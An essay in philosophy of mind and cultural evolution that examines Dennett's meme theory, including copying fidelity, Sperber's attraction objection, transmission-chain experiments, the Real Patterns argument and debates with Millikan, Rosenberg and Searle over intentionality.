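Dennett cared about copying accuracy because of what biologists call the error catastrophe. Selection can preserve a sequence only if accurate copies appear faster than errors destroy them. In a passage that *Mental Evolution* quotes, he argued that without phonemes, spoken sounds would be hard to remember and would drift from their earlier versions until mutations accumulated faster than selection could act on them.

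A hypothetical example shows how much a word's survival depends on accurate copying. Suppose a five-phoneme word passes through 20 speakers, each of whom learns it only from the one before. That makes 5 × 20 = 100 acts of copying. If each phoneme is copied correctly with probability *q*, and errors are independent, the word arrives intact with probability *q*¹⁰⁰.

A single speaker passes the word on intact with probability *q*⁵. If the number of copies of each rival word stays constant, this word will die out unless people repeat it at least 1/*q*⁵ times as often as its rivals.

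| Accuracy per phoneme | Word intact after one speaker | Word intact after 20 speakers | How often people must repeat it, compared with its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 1.005 times |
| 99% | 95% | 37% | 1.05 times |
| 80% | 33% | about 1 in 5 billion | 3.05 times |

A word can therefore survive imperfect copying. At 99% accuracy, a chain of 20 speakers will probably corrupt the word, but it will stay in circulation if people repeat it about 5% more often than its rivals. At 80%, they would have to repeat it three times as often as its rivals just to make up for the errors.

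Longer items need much more accurate copying. If people copy each phoneme with 99% accuracy, a story of 1,000 phonemes, about a minute and a half of speech, would be repeated word for word only about once in 23,000 tellings. No story is popular enough to make up for that, yet people have passed on stories for centuries. Rhyme, rote learning and the correction of whole words all help, but mostly people remember what happened and retell it in their own words.

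The calculation also fits ordinary words poorly, because a child learns "dog" from dozens of people, not from one person at the end of a chain, so one speaker's slip makes little difference. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, point out that learners who average over several people's versions can keep a tradition stable even when each act of copying is poor. Phonemes are therefore one of several sources of stability, and Dennett's passage makes them sound more indispensable than they are.

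### Reconstruction instead of copying

Claidière and colleagues also make a more basic objection, which goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argued that two cultural items can be almost identical and linked by a chain of causes without memetic inheritance. He set three conditions for a true copy, which On Memetics' *Daniel Dennett* (2013) quotes. The original must cause the copy, the copy must resemble it in relevant respects, and the information that makes the copy similar must come from the original.

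Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions but fails the third. One person's laughter sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber called this triggered reproduction.

Sperber's own illustration compares a meaningless scribble with a five-pointed star. If people copy the scribble in turn, each working from the previous drawing, it will soon be unrecognisable. The star will survive, and a lopsided star may even come out straighter, because everyone recognises it and draws a star in the usual way. Sperber thinks the star does better because people are not really copying it. Scott-Phillips (2017) ran this thought experiment as a real one in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*. He concluded that some cultural items are stable because people find them easy to produce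 again, and that accurate copying contributes little to their stability.

Claidière and colleagues give the example of a student taking notes who correctly writes a word that the lecturer has misspelled on the board. If people only preserved what they received, the misspelling would have become the new model. Instead, the lecturer's version prompted the student to reconstruct the correct spelling from memory. When many people alter what they receive in the same direction, their versions converge on a particular form, which Sperber and his colleagues call an attractor.

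They constructed a small model, with invented numbers, to show how far attraction can depart from selection. English speakers have borrowed the Latin word "data" and pronounce it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". Each utterance of "dar-ta" leads to 5 more of "dar-ta" in the next period. It also leads to 4 of "day-ta", because that pronunciation fits English better and some hearers switch to it. Each utterance of "day-ta" leads to 5 more of "day-ta" but only 0.1 of "dar-ta". If *D* and *Y* are the numbers of each,

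next *D* = 5*D* + 0.1*Y*
next *Y* = 4*D* + 5*Y*

"Day-ta" starts with 0.1% of all utterances and settles at 86%, although neither pronunciation is better at producing more of itself. Each utterance of "dar-ta" leads to 9 new utterances of the word, in either pronunciation, compared with 5.1 for "day-ta", but "dar-ta" loses because so many of those 9 are "day-ta". A biologist might call this biased mutation, and On Memetics argues that the theory of memes can treat such transformations as mutations. It can, but then mutation rather than selection explains the outcome.

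The example of the student is less damaging to Dennett. She ignored the model she was given and took the correct spelling from memory, but she had learned that spelling by copying many others, in books and from teachers. Nothing in human psychology favours the first "a" in "separate", and many people write "seperate" when left to themselves. Laughter is different, since people laugh even if they have never heard anyone do it. Sperber's third condition applies to one event at a time, so it does not distinguish the two cases, though only laughter needs no copying at any stage.

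Claidière and colleagues count existing cultural traits, as well as human psychology, among the causes of attraction, and they treat selection as a special case of it. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* notes that attraction in this sense covers every instance of cultural change. Attraction defined this broadly is not an alternative to selection, and the dispute is about how much of culture each kind of process explains.

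### Midwifery and drift

Dennett accepted Sperber's description of the star but not his conclusion. He and McKay answered that an alphabet is a shared stock of triggers, and that it makes accurate copying possible in cells as well as in culture. A cell also adds information when it copies DNA. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, Dennett granted that a trigger may not be a parent, but said that it provides "at least a bit of midwifery" by helping a type to multiply.

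Rathkopf illustrates the disagreement with an app that recognises music. Someone hears a song, identifies it with the app and buys it. The purchased file derives from the studio recording, so the performance the customer heard is not its parent in Sperber's sense. Dennett thought this did not matter, because hearing the song still led to another copy, and songs that prompt people to identify and buy them will multiply.

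This is a good reply when whole types compete. The customer bought this song rather than another because it was playing, and selection between songs needs no more than that. But the reply does not work for variants within a type. If students write "separate" whichever spelling the lecturer uses, no new spelling can spread, however convenient. DNA avoids this problem because a wrong letter is still a letter. If a C replaces a G and the cell fails to repair it, later copying preserves the C just as faithfully. Phonemes work the same way: someone who mishears "pat" as "bat" will pass on "bat". But Molly knows how to spell, so she removes variants that Billy would have passed on, and the cook knows enough to remove still more. The better people understand what they are copying, the fewer accidental variants remain for selection.

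Rathkopf found another weakness in Dennett's view that two items belong to the same type if people judge them similar. That view lets Dennett say that the student faithfully copied the lecturer's word, because people largely agree about spelling. They do not agree in fashion, where one admirer of a jacket copies the cut and another finds a jacket of the same colour. Rathkopf argued that where judgments vary this much, an item's success no longer depends predictably on its own features but on who happened to see what in it, which is drift rather than selection. Drift cannot explain why a practice is well adapted, and explaining adaptations that nobody designed was Dennett's main reason for believing in memes.

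This seems right when people's judgments differ at random. If most people misjudge in the same direction, the result is a steady shift towards an attractor, as in the "data" example, which is not drift either.

### Chains of learners

Researchers study these processes with transmission chains, in which each participant learns from what the previous one produced, as in the game of whispers. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008), Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith used invented languages. They combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement to make 27 moving pictures, and gave them random nonsense names. The first learner studied the names of 14 pictures and then named all 27. The second learner was taught from those answers, and so on through chains of ten people. The learners did not know that anyone would learn from their answers.

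The languages became easier to learn as they passed along the chains, at first by losing words. One chain ended up with only five names, including a single name for everything that moved sideways. In a second experiment, the researchers filtered the training material so that no learner saw the same name for two pictures. The languages could no longer simplify in that way, and the names developed meaningful parts instead. In one chain, without any learner designing it, the beginning of a name came to indicate the colour, the middle the shape and the end the movement.

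The outcome is close to what Dennett's theory predicts, because names that people found easy to learn lasted, and the result looked designed. But each learner had to name 13 pictures whose names they had never seen, so they had to guess from the names they had studied. Some of their guesses became part of the next person's language. This reconstruction explains most of the order in the final languages, while copying explains why particular syllables persisted within a chain and differed between chains.

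Nicolas Claidière, Smith, Kirby and Joël Fagot ran a similar experiment with baboons, published as *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014). Each baboon briefly saw a grid of 16 squares on a touchscreen, four of them highlighted, and then had to touch those four. Its response, right or wrong, became the pattern for the next baboon, in six chains of 12 that began with random patterns. Later baboons made fewer errors, and the patterns increasingly consisted of four adjoining squares, such as a line or a block. Different chains came to favour different shapes.

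Each pattern had only one successor, so none could become common by gaining more copiers. Joined-up patterns survived a turn unchanged more often than scattered ones, which is a weak kind of selection. When a baboon made a mistake, scattered patterns tended to become joined-up, which is attraction. Copying mattered too, because if the baboons had just produced the shapes they found easiest, all the chains should have ended up alike. But in both studies the experimenters decided who learned from whom, so neither tested how ideas spread when people choose whom to copy and repeat only what they like.

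### Recipes, tales and theories

Claidière and colleagues accept, at least as a "defensible simplification", that children imitate the sound of a new word. They also expect selection to matter more for the sounds of words than for their meanings. But they deny that the rest of culture works like the sounds of words.

Dennett and McKay tried to extend the model by widening the idea of an alphabet. A musician who sees a note written too low on the page reads it as the intended note. Someone building a wagon from a sketch makes the wheels round even if they aren't round in the sketch. An experienced potter can watch a colleague and immediately learn and reproduce the technique, while a beginner could not. In each case, training has supplied categories that serve the same function as phonemes. The comparison is plausible for crafts made up of standard steps, though only people with the training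 share the categories.

Claidière and colleagues contrast a child learning to tie her shoes, who does best to copy exactly, with an experienced cook, who adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. But some cooks have good reason to copy exactly. *Mental Evolution* takes an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In the nineteenth century, the Yandruwandha people of Australia made flour from the spore cases of a fern and prepared it using an elaborate recipe. Only a few of the steps, including mixing the flour with ash, made the food digestible, and nobody knew which ones. A cook who doesn't know what a step is for can't work it out if she forgets it, so copying every step is safest. Cases like this are Dennett's best evidence outside language, because selection could have improved the recipe without anyone understanding it.

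Folktales are harder to treat as memes. In another model with invented numbers, Claidière and colleagues suppose that each person who knows a tale tells it to six listeners, and that a listener has to hear it five times to remember it. Each person who knows it then produces 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 others, and the tale spreads. They accept that this could be described as selection by counting only the memories or only the tellings, but that would ignore how each listener combines several tellings into one version and then finds new words for it. Some customs also change without close copying of any one example. Where painters can choose where a sitter looks, portraits tend over time to show the sitter looking straight at the viewer, which Claidière and colleagues attribute to people's sensitivity to direct eye contact.

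Theories are least like sounds, because someone who understands a theory can reconstruct a missing part. A physics student who has forgotten a step in a derivation can work it out again, and two students who do this will agree because the mathematics determines the answer. Their agreement is evidence of understanding rather than copying. *The Trouble with Memes* holds that accurate transmission is the exception throughout culture. In 1995, Dennett had already listed high mutation rates among the obstacles to a science of memes. Aunger replied in *Introduction* that such claims are empirical, and that researchers had made little effort to test them because the claims seemed obvious.

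Rathkopf expects the theory of memes to apply mainly where people understand little and copy strictly. The sounds of words and the Yandruwandha recipe fit that description, but many of the ideas on Dennett's original list do not. Chess, which was on the list, suggests that Rathkopf's limit is slightly too narrow. Players understand the rules and still copy them exactly, because two people cannot play unless they follow the same rules.

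## In what sense beliefs are real and memes have interests

Dennett's memes include words and recipes, whose copies anyone can count, and also ideas that people believe. But he held that a person's belief is only a pattern that an interpreter finds in what the person says and does. This looks like a double standard. If beliefs are less than fully real, it is hard to see how he could say without qualification that the ideas people believe exist, have ancestors and multiply. His defence is that a pattern can be fully real without being a particular thing in anyone's head.

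Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity in *Real Patterns*, his 1991 defence of mild realism. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by taking the chair apart. Physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. Other points are just as well defined but useless, such as Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. He asked what makes some abstract objects worth believing in, and left aside whether they exist in some ultimate sense.

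### Patterns and noise

Dennett's test case was a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that the rows form five black squares. He called this design "bar code". The program that printed the pictures also got some dots wrong at random. The noise levels for frames A to F were 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50%, according to notes on the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys (2008), *Emergence*. At 50%, nobody can tell the result from random dots, although the same program produced it.

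Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend. Reporting every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A shorter message might describe the bar code and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is a description of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", that is shorter than the dot-by-dot report. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one with no description shorter than the series itself.

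Dennett did not work out the savings, but a rough calculation is easy. It takes about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900. Frame D has about nine wrong dots, so listing them takes about 90 bits. Frame B has about 90, and listing those takes 900 bits, which saves nothing. Dennett's own illustration, a list of exceptions, therefore works only for frame D. Better codes exist, however. If *p* is the proportion of noise, the best possible code needs on average 900 × *H*(*p*) bits for the exceptions, where

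*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code | Correct bets on the next dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 99% |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 90% |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 75% |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 | 67% |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 50% |

The bar code is therefore real in every frame except F. It is only just real in frame E, because the saving there is 77 bits minus the bits needed to describe the bars.

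The last column of the table reflects another of Dennett's tests, whether people could get rich by betting on the pattern. In his example, Jones bets on the bar code in frame E and accepts frequent errors. Brown finds a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and cuts the errors to 5%. But each of Brown's predictions takes more work, so Jones can place more bets and make just as much money. Dennett concluded that both patterns are real, and that which one is worth using depends on how much errors matter and how much work the calculation takes. He thought that genetic and cultural evolution had already settled most such choices by shaping people's senses and everyday concepts.

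Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's definition is, and proposes a stricter one. Under this definition, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short computer program can faithfully translate the system's states into the pattern. Requiring a short program guards against interpreters who find whatever they like in the data by lengthening their rules of interpretation.

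### The Game of Life

The dots in the frames do nothing, so Dennett turned to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours and either on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the whole physics of the game, so anyone who applies it patiently can predict the future of the grid without error.

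Some groups of cells are worth naming. One is the glider, a shape of five cells that reappears after four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. The cells themselves only go on and off, but an observer can predict where the glider will be without checking each one. Another, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predictions based on these shapes are less reliable than applying the rule to every cell, because stray cells can break up either shape.

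Mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer could be built from such parts. A version that also reproduced itself would need about ten trillion cells and, at a millimetre per cell, a screen three kilometres wide. It could be programmed to play chess against itself. Someone who knew this could ignore the cells, work out White's best move, and so predict what trillions of cells would do over hundreds of thousands of ticks, while someone who didn't would see a haze of flickering dots.

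In the Game of Life, the chess player is there to find even though nobody lacks any information. This counts against the suspicion that people talk about beliefs only because they don't know enough about brains. Dennett gave a similar answer to the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose example Bayne retells. Nozick imagined Martians who could predict the closing prices on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. He suggested that beliefs might then exist only for observers with human limitations. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a pattern that was really there.

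### Applying the test to beliefs and memes

Beliefs pass the test easily. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if a brick is thrown at him, because he will see it coming and not want to be hit. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the light from the brick and the signals in his nerves. Dennett added that beliefs are causes in the ordinary experimental sense. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean affects the size of the crowd more than the colour of the lettering does.

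Memes can be real patterns too, but a pattern must also spread by copying to count as a meme. Suppose a collector owns 1,000 copies of a chain letter, each 2,000 characters long. A full transcript would take two million characters, while one copy of the letter with a list of differences would take far fewer. Because this shorter description exists, the letter is a real pattern by Dennett's definition. Recordings of 1,000 people laughing would also have a great deal in common, but that doesn't make laughter a meme, because people do not learn to laugh by copying.

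Copied mistakes form a further pattern. If one person wrote "forturne" for "fortune", and 300 later letters descend from that copy, the collector can record the mistake once for the whole branch. A family tree therefore shortens the description again, because the letters really have ancestors. Editors of ancient texts also use shared mistakes to work out which manuscript came from which. To show that natural selection was at work, the collector would also have to find that a letter's wording helps predict how many descendants it has.

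Dennett therefore holds beliefs and ideas to the same standard. A belief is a pattern in one person's behaviour, and an idea that spreads is a pattern across many people. But his article raises a problem for anyone who wants to count ideas. In another of his examples, Jones and Brown try to interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones may blame noise for his failure to predict it, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. Dennett thought that two such interpretations could do equally well in the long run, and that no further fact would then settle which beliefs were really hers.

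Selection among memes depends on how many copies each has, but on Dennett's view there may be no single correct count. Suppose Brown and Jones both find that 60 out of 100 villagers believe in hell. A generation later, Brown finds 66 believers and Jones finds 54, so Brown thinks the idea is spreading and Jones thinks it is dying out. If both predict the villagers' behaviour equally well, Dennett can't say that either is wrong.

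Dennett could reply that such cases are rare. *On the nature of purpose*, a blog post about his exchange of letters with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, quotes his comparison with crosswords. It is hard to devise even a small crossword with two complete solutions, and far harder to produce two equally good translations of everything people have ever said, so wholesale disagreement is unlikely. But this argument does not help much with people who half believe in hell, and a census of an idea would include many such people. The problem hardly arises for words or chain letters, which is another reason they suit his theory best.

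### Fodor, Churchland and Rosenberg

Fodor's theory of belief would make memes easier to understand than Dennett's does. If believing something means having a sentence of the language of thought in one's brain, an idea spreads when the same sentence appears in another brain, and scientists could in principle count the copies. Dennett called this "industrial-strength Realism" and thought the evidence did not require it. He suggested that beliefs seem so definite because people express them in separate words, while the underlying brain states are much less clear-cut. He illustrated this with a second set of pictures, in which a simple process sharpened blurred bands of dots until they looked much like the bar code, though no program had ever printed a clean edge. On this view, two people can share a belief without having matching structures in their brains, so Dennett had to give up the simplest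 account of what people copy when they copy an idea.

Paul Churchland had a similar picture of the brain, but he expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than belief that people would stop talking about beliefs, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett conceded that this might happen, but pointed out that a more accurate description can be too cumbersome to use. An eliminativist like Churchland can't consistently say that belief in hell is a meme, since in his view nobody believes anything. He could still say that people copy the word "hell", paintings of hell, and the habit of crossing themselves. Dennett's later definition of memes as ways of doing things would therefore suit an eliminativist better than his original one, that memes are roughly ideas.

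Alex Rosenberg holds a combination of this kind. Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, denies that anything in the brain is about anything else. His main evidence comes from research on rats. Neuroscientists record which cells fire in and around a rat's hippocampus, and in what order. From this they can tell where the rat is, which way it is heading and which path it will choose, without using the intentional stance. Human brains contain the same types of neuron, so Rosenberg concludes that people have no beliefs either. Yet he also thinks that natural selection explains human behaviour, and he wrote in his letters to Dennett that Darwinism is "the only game in town".

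These two views are consistent as long as selection acts on things like sounds, gestures and tools. But Rosenberg cannot then explain an idea's success by what it means. A chain letter's threat works because readers understand it. He could correctly say that the ink makes neurons fire and the neurons make people copy the letter. But the same threat would work in Spanish, in Braille or over the telephone, as long as people understood it, and a list of neural firings would not show what these cases have in common.

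The research on rats is also weaker evidence than Rosenberg suggests. It shows that a scientist with electrodes can predict a rat's behaviour without referring to beliefs, just as a patient observer can predict the Game of Life without referring to gliders. Dennett never said that the intentional stance was the only way to predict behaviour. He could also say that if scientists can read a rat's location from its brain cells, the cells carry information about its location.

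Rosenberg has a better argument from the track record of everyday psychology. Everyday psychology works best for a few people nearby over a short time, gets worse as the number of people and the distances grow, and has barely improved in thousands of years. This should worry Dennett, because a history of memes that relies on what people believed has to cover whole populations over centuries, where everyday psychology works worst.

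In their letters, Rosenberg also challenged Dennett to explain how reasons could become causes. *On the nature of purpose* answers on Dennett's behalf that people represent reasons and pass them on. For example, a parent tells a child to eat apples because they are healthy, and the child eats more apples as a result. Rosenberg thinks selection explains such purposes away, while Dennett thinks it explains how they came to exist.

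### What memes are supposed to want

Parents can state their reasons for recommending apples, but Dennett thought that most reasons in nature had never been stated. Birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics because birds with better wings left more descendants, although no bird ever worked those principles out. Dennett called these principles free-floating rationales. In *Real Patterns*, he placed such regularities between the orbits of planets, which have no purpose, and the behaviour of someone who consults a rulebook.

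Memes have interests in this sense. A threat is in a chain letter's interest if letters with threats were copied more often and letters now contain threats for that reason. It would not be in the letter's interest if every letter descended from one that happened to contain a threat, and the threat never affected how many people copied it. Saying that a threat is in the letter's interest is therefore a claim about the letter's history, and does not imply that a sheet of paper has thoughts.

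Ruth Millikan doubted that memes have purposes of their own, but she could accept all of this. In her theory too, a thing's purpose comes from what it was selected for, and the thing need not know its purpose. Her doubt was an empirical one about whether human learning regularly produces memes with their own purposes.

In his reply by way of Boudry, Dennett relied on the biologist David McFarland's distinction between a goal function and a cost function. The goal function describes what would be best for an animal's genes. Animals can't calculate this, so evolution has given them simpler aims, described by the cost function, which usually lead to similar results. Songbirds, for example, feed the open mouths in their nests, which usually belong to their own chicks. But sometimes a mouth belongs to a cuckoo, and the work of feeding it does the songbird's genes no good.

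Dennett concluded that an animal's purposes can differ from those of its genes, and that parasites can evolve to exploit the difference, as the lancet fluke exploits the ant. Millikan already distinguishes people's purposes from those of their genes, so she has to accept that there is a difference to exploit. The remaining dispute is over how often memes have exploited it.

This reflects a deeper disagreement about what purposes are. Millikan thinks a purpose is a fact about history. According to her essay *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Dennett considered the intentional stance more basic than the design stance, and so thought there was always some freedom in interpreting nature's purposes, as there is in interpreting people's.

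Dennett's view seems circular. He argued in 1971 that the intentional stance works on evolved creatures because selection has made them behave sensibly. If biologists also need the stance to find out what selection favoured, neither claim can independently support the other. In simple cases, however, researchers can avoid the circle. They could send out chain letters with and without threats and count the copies, and would not have to interpret the letters' interests. Millikan's view of purposes therefore gives the theory of memes a firmer basis than Dennett's does.

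### A vending machine in Panama

Most people would say that their own purposes and thoughts are different, because these have meaning without a history of selection or an interpreter to supply it. Philosophers call this original intentionality, as opposed to the derived intentionality of maps and sentences. Dennett and Haugeland challenged the distinction in 1987 with the example of a "two-bitser", an American vending machine that accepts quarters.

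A quarter puts the machine into a physical state called Q. Some metal slugs put it into the same state, and people then say that the machine has made a mistake. This is a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want it to detect quarters, not because of anything inside the machine.

Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. The machine works as before, but a US quarter now counts as a slug. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then its state means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin. If the machine arrived by accident, its state means nothing at first and comes to mean "quarter-balboa" once people use the machine to accept those coins. Dennett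 noted that Millikan agreed with him about this.

Few people object to the idea that the meaning of a vending machine's state depends on its history and use. Dennett thought the same was true of people's mental states. He imagined taking a man called Jones to a planet with "schmorses", animals that only an expert could distinguish from horses. When Jones sees one, he may wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse. Fodor, John Searle, Saul Kripke and others thought there must be a fact about which of these Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it, but Dennett thought there might not be.

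His other example was a shopping list, whose marks on paper have only derived meaning. Dennett held that if the shopper memorises the list instead, whatever stores it in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink. An opponent could reply that both versions get their meaning from the shopper's intention to buy milk, and that this intention is original. To answer this, Dennett needed to show that the intention is derived too.

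Dennett argued that human intentionality, like that of computers, is derived. It comes from natural selection and is "a triumph of Mother Nature's high tech". Nanay (2006) calls this a surprising strategy. Other philosophers who wanted to put people and computers on the same footing denied that the intentionality of computers is derived.

"Derived" has changed its meaning here. A map is about Dublin because a person with thoughts about Dublin drew it, but selection has no thoughts to pass on. Dennett was claiming that meaning can arise gradually from processes that have none. If so, people and memes ultimately get their purposes from the same kind of source, which raises the question of whether those purposes are equally real.

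### As-if purposes and real ones

Searle distinguished three cases in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A thirsty person really has a desire to drink. A French sentence about thirst has meaning because French speakers give it one. A dry lawn is "thirsty" only as a figure of speech, and Searle called this as-if intentionality. A tune would "want" people to hum it only in this as-if sense.

Dennett seems to face a dilemma. If something has desires whenever the intentional stance predicts its behavior well, then a tune might have them as literally as a person does. If a tune only behaves as if it had desires, then perhaps the same is true of people, since he applied the same stance to them.

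Dennett replied by asking what as-if desires are supposed to lack. In *Get Real* (1994), he discussed Cog, a humanoid robot that engineers were building at MIT. He wrote that the engineers would not care whether Cog had "intrinsic intentionality" unless a robot without it would blunder about or fail to learn. He did not see what would be missing if Cog could find a thorn in its finger, recognise it as harmful and pull it out. Searle would not have accepted this test, because he thought intentionality depends on what goes on inside a system and need not show in its behaviour. Bayne also notes that Dennett seemed less sure near the end of his life, when he wrote that people can hardly help taking the intentional stance towards ChatGPT, but that this does not settle whether it has beliefs.

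A better reply uses the test from *Real Patterns*. Calling a lawn thirsty predicts only that it will recover if someone waters it, which a gardener could say just as briefly without mentioning thirst. With people, the intentional stance saves a great deal of work. If a woman wants to get to the station and finds the road closed, we can predict that she will look for another route, even if she has never been in that situation before. Nobody knows how to make such predictions as easily without referring to beliefs and desires.

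By this standard, talking about what memes want is much less useful. A single copy of a chain letter does nothing different when its reader is sceptical. Chain letters adapt only over many rounds of copying, because people copy some versions more than others. We can describe this process without mentioning wants.

Dennett's account of memes also relies heavily on words for what people do, such as "competing" and "planning". A common objection is that these metaphors distract readers from the psychological and social processes that determine whether people learn a habit, remember it and repeat it, and that Dennett's main points can be restated without them. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) had written that science is never free of metaphors and that he wanted to replace bad ones with better ones. If the restatement leaves nothing out, the theory itself is not a metaphor, and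 the objection is only to how Dennett presents it. But then his talk of what memes want is useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, such as that a habit might spread without benefiting anyone who has it.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that even this use has dangers. He argued that talk of agents with agendas appeals to habits of mind that people developed for dealing with one another, and encourages them to see hidden schemers behind biological and cultural change. He based his own account of evolution on populations whose members vary, inherit features and reproduce at different rates. The warning applies with some force to memes, because imagining what a religion or a slogan might "want" is much easier than showing that selection shaped it.

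Dennett thought that agency comes in degrees, with no sharp line between real agents and apparent ones. In his reply to Boudry, he was happy to say what a fish wants, and "in the same spirit" what an oak tree wants. In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), he and the biologist Michael Levin argued that even single cells have agendas, though they understand nothing. In Dennett's view, an organism has more agency the more flexibly it pursues its aims.

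Memes rank very low on this scale. A printed chain letter cannot adjust to anything, whereas an oak in the shade grows towards the light. Dennett can therefore say that human desires and the interests of memes differ enormously, but in degree. Searle's followers will reply that no amount of flexibility adds up to a real desire. That objection applies to Dennett's whole theory of mind and does not depend on his account of memes.

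## Meaning and what makes two copies the same meme

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett argued that two items are copies of the same meme because of what they mean, so they do not need to share any wording. He called the meme "primarily a semantic classification", as opposed to a syntactic one, which would sort items by form, such as a sequence of letters or a pattern of brain cells. Copies of a chain letter are easy to count because they share most of their wording, but ideas that people translate, summarise or explain in their own words have no common wording.

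### Stories without a shared text

Benjamin Franklin had the idea of bifocals in the eighteenth century, and a child today can pick it up by seeing a parent's pair. Dennett thought it would be astonishing if the same arrangement of brain cells stored the idea in both heads. Genes are easier to compare because living things share a chemical code. A gene that helps build eyes in mice, for example, has almost the same sequence as one that does so in fruit flies. Brains probably have no common code, and even if neuroscientists found one, it would not cover the copies of an idea in books, drawings and spectacles.

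Dennett's best-known illustration compares *Romeo and Juliet* with *West Side Story*, a musical that moves the plot to New York's street gangs. The two works share no text, or even a series of statements that someone could translate from one into the other. They share the predicament that Shakespeare and Arthur Laurents, who wrote the musical's script, wanted audiences to think about. Dennett concluded that people can recognise what the works have in common only by taking the intentional stance, which here means treating the characters as people with beliefs and desires.

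Sharing a meaning is not enough, however. Dennett agreed with the philosopher David Hull that two identical cultural items are the same meme only if they have a common ancestor. Octopuses and dolphins have similar eyes that evolved separately. Likewise, if two playwrights independently wrote about lovers from feuding families, their plays would not share a meme. *West Side Story* does share one with *Romeo and Juliet*, since its creators said that they took the idea from Shakespeare.

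The two conditions are hard to apply together. If two distant cultures both use boats, we can't infer that either copied the other, since boats are useful everywhere. If both paint eyes on the bows, copying is a little more likely. If both paint blue hexagons there, copying is almost certain, because nothing else would lead them to the same choice. Arbitrary details of form are therefore the best evidence of descent, but a classification by meaning ignores them. Dennett accepted that the more abstractly researchers define a meme, the less able they are to trace its ancestry. He saw this as a limit on what they can find out, not as a reason to doubt that memes have ancestors. Aunger nevertheless considers Dennett's discussion perhaps the best-developed attack on the idea of a science of memes.

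Dan Sperber objected that abstract things cannot cause anything. If a Mornay sauce gives a guest indigestion, the cause is that the host read a particular copy of the recipe and followed it badly, not the recipe in the abstract. Dennett agreed, but replied that scientists often make better predictions by ignoring such details. Anyone can predict that moths with camouflaged wings have sharp-eyed predators, without knowing the chemistry of wings or eyes.

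### Whether counting needs an observer

If meaning determines what counts as a copy, and meaning depends on interpretation, then whether ideas evolve might seem to depend on an interpreter. Aaron Lynch, another writer on memes, built this dependence into his definition. Aunger reports that Lynch described a meme as an item of memory "identified using the abstraction system of the observer". Derek Gatherer tried to avoid the problem by counting only behaviour and artefacts, such as songs and pots, but someone still has to decide which pots are of the same kind.

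An invented example shows that this dependence can be harmless. Suppose that theatres put on 50 productions of *Romeo and Juliet* and 50 loose adaptations of it in one decade, then 40 productions and 90 adaptations in the next. A critic who counts only Shakespeare's play finds a fall of 20%, while one who counts every version of the story finds a rise from 100 to 130, or 30%. The two findings are compatible because the critics are counting different things, like a biologist who counts lions and another who counts all cats. Their choice of what to count does not change which performances took place or which ones inspired others.

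The choice of what to count is not arbitrary either, because it depends on which feature gets the play copied. If theatres revive the play for its plot, we should study the wider class that includes adaptations, since they share that plot. The number of adaptations doesn't matter if theatres revive the play for its verse.

All of this assumes that each performance either tells the story or does not. To defend that assumption, Dennett needed to explain what things with the same meaning have in common. He tried to do this in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* with a theory of semantic information.

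### Design worth getting

Engineers measure information in bits, using a theory by the mathematician Claude Shannon that deliberately leaves out meaning. Dennett's "semantic information" is closer to know-how. He defined it as "design worth getting", or whatever helps a creature do something better. *Mental Evolution* repeats his example of Marco Polo, who supposedly brought noodles back from China. Polo did not need to write down a recipe, because Italian cooks could have boiled the noodles, worked out how to make more, and copied one another's results.

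Dennett concluded from this that semantic information has value only relative to whoever receives it. He also concluded that people can roughly compare amounts of it in a particular situation but cannot usefully measure it in units, and that it can be stored or passed from one person to another without being encoded.

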